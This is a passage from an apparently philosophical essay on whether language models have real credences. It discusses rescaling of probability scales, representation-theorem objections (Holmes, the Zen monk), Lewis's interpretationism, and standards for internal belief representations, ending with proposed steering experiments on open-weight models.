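The best reply is that the scale is a convention, so 0.7 and 7.3 are the same degree of belief, just as 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. But the two accounts of the job applicant differ by more than a convention, because an offer is more likely than a rejection in only one of them.

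If the scale is a convention, as this reply holds, then "the model's credences obey the addition rule" can only mean that they add up on some suitable scale. "Twice as confident" also needs care, since credences of 0.6 and 0.3 become 6.4 and 3.7, and the first is no longer twice the second. Some changes of scale don't even preserve equal spacing. An interpreter could square every credence and have the agent take square roots before deciding. The choices would be the same, but the evenly spaced credences 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would become 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. Someone who thinks credences are real therefore has to say which features of the numbers are real. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* makes this demand, arguing that without an answer it is unclear what even the ordinary description in probabilities means.

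A language model could present the same puzzle. Suppose a model bets on three election candidates as if its credences were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but states 0.74, 0.18 and 0.18, as the Bayesian Sampler would predict. The stated numbers are $0.8p + 0.1$, which is a rescaling of the same form as Zynda's. We could say that the model has coherent credences and distorts them when it reports them, or that it has incoherent credences and corrects for them when it bets. It isn't obvious that these are different hypotheses about the model. Either way, the report misleads a user, who will read "18%" as an ordinary probability.

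### When fit and belief come apart

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against inferring belief from fit. They point out that a bank machine isn't a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though we can represent it as one. An interpretationist can answer that this description fits only a narrow range of behavior, since a human teller would also give directions to the station and leave if the building caught fire. This answer implies that a good fit to a language model's choices on a few kinds of prompt is also weak evidence that the model has beliefs, unless the same credences predict what it does elsewhere.

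Their example of Sherlock Holmes is harder to answer. Holmes is struck on the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain course of action will endanger her, yet he prefers one that will keep her safe. A representation theorem works only from preferences, so it still assigns him his old credences and utilities.

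An interpretationist will probably deny that anyone could be in this state. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and point out that it assumes a connection between preference and belief that the theorem doesn't supply. If Holmes talks, reasons and feels exactly as he did before, it is hard to see what would make Moriarty's credences his own. If he talks or feels differently, the interpreter has evidence about his credences beyond his choices. Something similar can happen in a model, as when training by Sun and colleagues improved decisions more than stated probabilities.

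Meacham and Weisberg also argue that real people don't meet the theorems' conditions in the first place. People give in to temptation against their better judgment. Many who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk, so fear can interfere with the effect of belief on action. A defender could settle for an approximate fit, or say only what an agent's credences would be if its preferences met the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg reject these weaker views as well, arguing that the link between the theorem's numbers and an agent's mind is unjustified if it is an empirical claim and uninteresting if it isn't.

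Both of the weaker views have problems when applied to language models. An approximate fit may identify the wrong credences. In one case, the coherent probabilities nearest to a model's distorted answers differed from the credences underlying those answers. Making a model's preferences meet the conditions would probably take further training, which could also change its beliefs.

### The monk

In *What are degrees of belief?*, Eriksson and Hájek (2007) describe a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. Like Joyce's Buddhist, he may think rain likely and snow unlikely, but he doesn't care about either, or about winning a bet on them. Since he is indifferent between all options, every credence function fits his choices equally well. If his credences were whatever best fitted his choices, there would be no fact about whether he thought rain more likely than snow.

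*Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) defends the approach that the monk example threatens. The approach goes back to Ramsey, who described the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Someone can be prepared to act without acting, so a defender can say that the monk's belief about rain is a state that *would* lead him to carry an umbrella if he wanted to stay dry.

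One objection to that reply is that giving the monk desires might change his beliefs, since perhaps he sees the weather clearly only because he wants nothing from it. The defender can answer by appealing to other people. If the monk is in the same internal state that makes ordinary people carry umbrellas, that state can count as confidence in rain because of what it usually does, even though it never leads him to act. An interpreter could apply the same test to a language model before and after training turns it from a model that only continues text into an agent that pursues goals. If an internal state guides the agent's bets on rain, finding that state in the earlier version would be some evidence that the earlier version had a credence too.

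David Lewis's version of interpretationism reduces the problem by treating choices as only part of the evidence. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he requires an interpreter to find beliefs and desires that make sense of what an agent does. The interpreter must also attribute the beliefs that someone with the agent's evidence and training should have, including mistaken ones. If the monk has been watching dark clouds gather, the interpreter has a reason to attribute to him a high credence in rain without seeing him choose anything.

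The same principle could help with the model that ordered a medical test. Its order fits a credence of 0.2 if it treats missed cases as especially bad, and a credence of 0.6 if it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the patient's record and the medical literature support a probability of about 0.2, Lewis's interpreter will prefer the first explanation. Evidence of this kind can't distinguish $p$ from $b$, since 0.2 is 2.8 on Zynda's scale and the record supports both equally. This is another reason to think $p$ and $b$ are the same hypothesis in different notations.

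### Literal credences in language models

Much of the research on language models assigns them credences without an argument of this kind. Keeling and Street make three claims about that practice:

- **What researchers mean.** Statements about a model's confidence are generally meant literally, as descriptions of its credences.
- **Whether the credences exist.** Their existence is plausible but unproven.
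- **Whether the measurements work.** Even if models have credences, current techniques may not detect them, so the published figures may generally be false.

These claims concern credences in the mentalist sense, as psychologically real states that, together with utilities, cause and explain behavior. On a behaviorist reading, common in economics, credences are formal constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's preferences. The examples of Holmes and the monk do little to undermine this reading, because it never meant credences to describe an agent's internal states. Interpretationism lies between the two, since it treats beliefs as real but holds that having them consists in fitting the right description.

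Keeling and Street think researchers have the mentalist reading in mind. A behaviorist would cite consistent choices as evidence of a model's credences, whereas researchers usually cited the confidence it reported or how often it gave an answer. Researchers also hoped to learn how a model processes information, which a construct derived from its choices couldn't show. On the mentalist reading, a model's credences would be the same kind of state as a person's, realized in a computer instead of a brain. A model could have them without any conscious experience.

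The best reason to attribute credences to models would be that credences explain what models can do. Degrees of confidence about the layout of a simulated building, for example, might explain how a model finds its way around and then describes it. But the model might instead have learned patterns in text that make the right descriptions likely. Researchers have also trained probes that use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street accept this as some evidence, but note that a probe could also succeed if the model had desires about the sentences and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth. Credences are therefore hard to separate from utilities in a model's internal activity, as they are in its choices.

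Keeling and Street also have doubts about measurement that don't concern temperature. Software often samples only from the most probable tokens, which can make a model's answers look more consistent than its probabilities are. Comparing the probability of "yes" with that of "no", as Hofweber and colleagues do, leaves out words like "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the proposition. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. Keeling and Street think that sampling repeatedly from the full distribution at temperature 1 would avoid the known distortions. But nobody has yet explained why the frequencies of the answers should reflect the model's credences.

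Interpretationists can accept some of these doubts and still attribute beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give an interpretationist account of chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. On any such account, an interpreter doesn't have to find a mechanism that links each answer to a stored credence. The bank machine shows the weakness of this approach. A machine that looked up every reply in an enormous stored table could behave exactly like a believer, but many people would deny that it believed anything.

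### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model for its beliefs. They doubt that bets can reveal the beliefs of a model that can't spend its winnings. They also say that language models don't plan for the long term and have few ways to affect the world, which describes the chatbots of 2024 better than the software agents built since. An experimenter has an advantage over someone studying a person, because the experimenter can inspect and alter the model's internal activity.

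They don't think that training a model to predict text rules out its having beliefs, since evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some areas. An internal representation should meet four standards to count as belief-like, and it can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Under the accuracy criterion, the representation should mostly be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. This resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only *reasonable* beliefs, which is closer to Lewis's principle, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the test sentences have to state settled facts, which are usually also easy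 to verify online, so the representation could be tracking verifiability instead of truth. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that identified true sentences well but had been trained without negated sentences. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

To be coherent, degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, stay the same when the wording changes, and extend to compound sentences. An experimenter can test this without knowing the facts. But a probe could pass the test while detecting what most Westerners believe, since those beliefs might also be roughly coherent. Zynda's example adds a complication, because a probe measures a position along some internal direction, and someone has to convert that position into a number. A poor choice of scale would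 make a coherent representation look incoherent.

**Uniformity** means that one method of decoding should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the internal direction for truth could differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical standard, which better techniques could make easier to meet.

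The model should use the representation to produce its answers. Suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain, and an experimenter alters its internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require any internal representation. But they think calling a model's states beliefs would be much less useful if nothing in the model met their standards.

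### Which claims the tests of 2026 bear on

The recent tests most directly address the claim that a model's choices fit expected utility with some credence function. Smolin and Wilder's results support this claim for the strongest models, but only for one proposition at a time. Incoherent stated probabilities are evidence against it only if models act on the probabilities they state.

These tests also supply the evidence from choices that Keeling and Street found missing in 2024, which strengthens the case for credences in the behaviorist sense. They support credences in the mentalist sense less directly. A credence would explain why a model's probabilities, medical decisions and bets all vary together from case to case. Unrelated habits of wording would not explain this, but a shared habit might, if the model had learned that texts that call something likely also tend to recommend acting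 on it.

The results on measurement are mixed. Yamin and colleagues found failures of sufficiency, as one would expect from Keeling and Street's doubts, but different kinds of answer agreed in Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, which suggests that the reports measure something. Keeling and Street's claim about whether researchers speak literally can be checked against the researchers' own wording, but not by testing a model. That claim fits some of the newer work less well, since Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether models have beliefs.

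These experiments mostly don't test the standards of uniformity and use, because those standards concern internal representations and the experiments studied what models wrote and chose. To connect the two kinds of evidence, an experimenter with an open-weight model could find an internal direction that tracks the hidden number inferred from the model's answers, then shift it. If the shift raised the model's credence in kidney disease from 0.15 to 0.25, the model should start recommending screening at a threshold of 20%, but still not at 33%, and start accepting a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. If its stated probability rose but its decisions stayed the same, the direction would control only how the model talks about likelihood.
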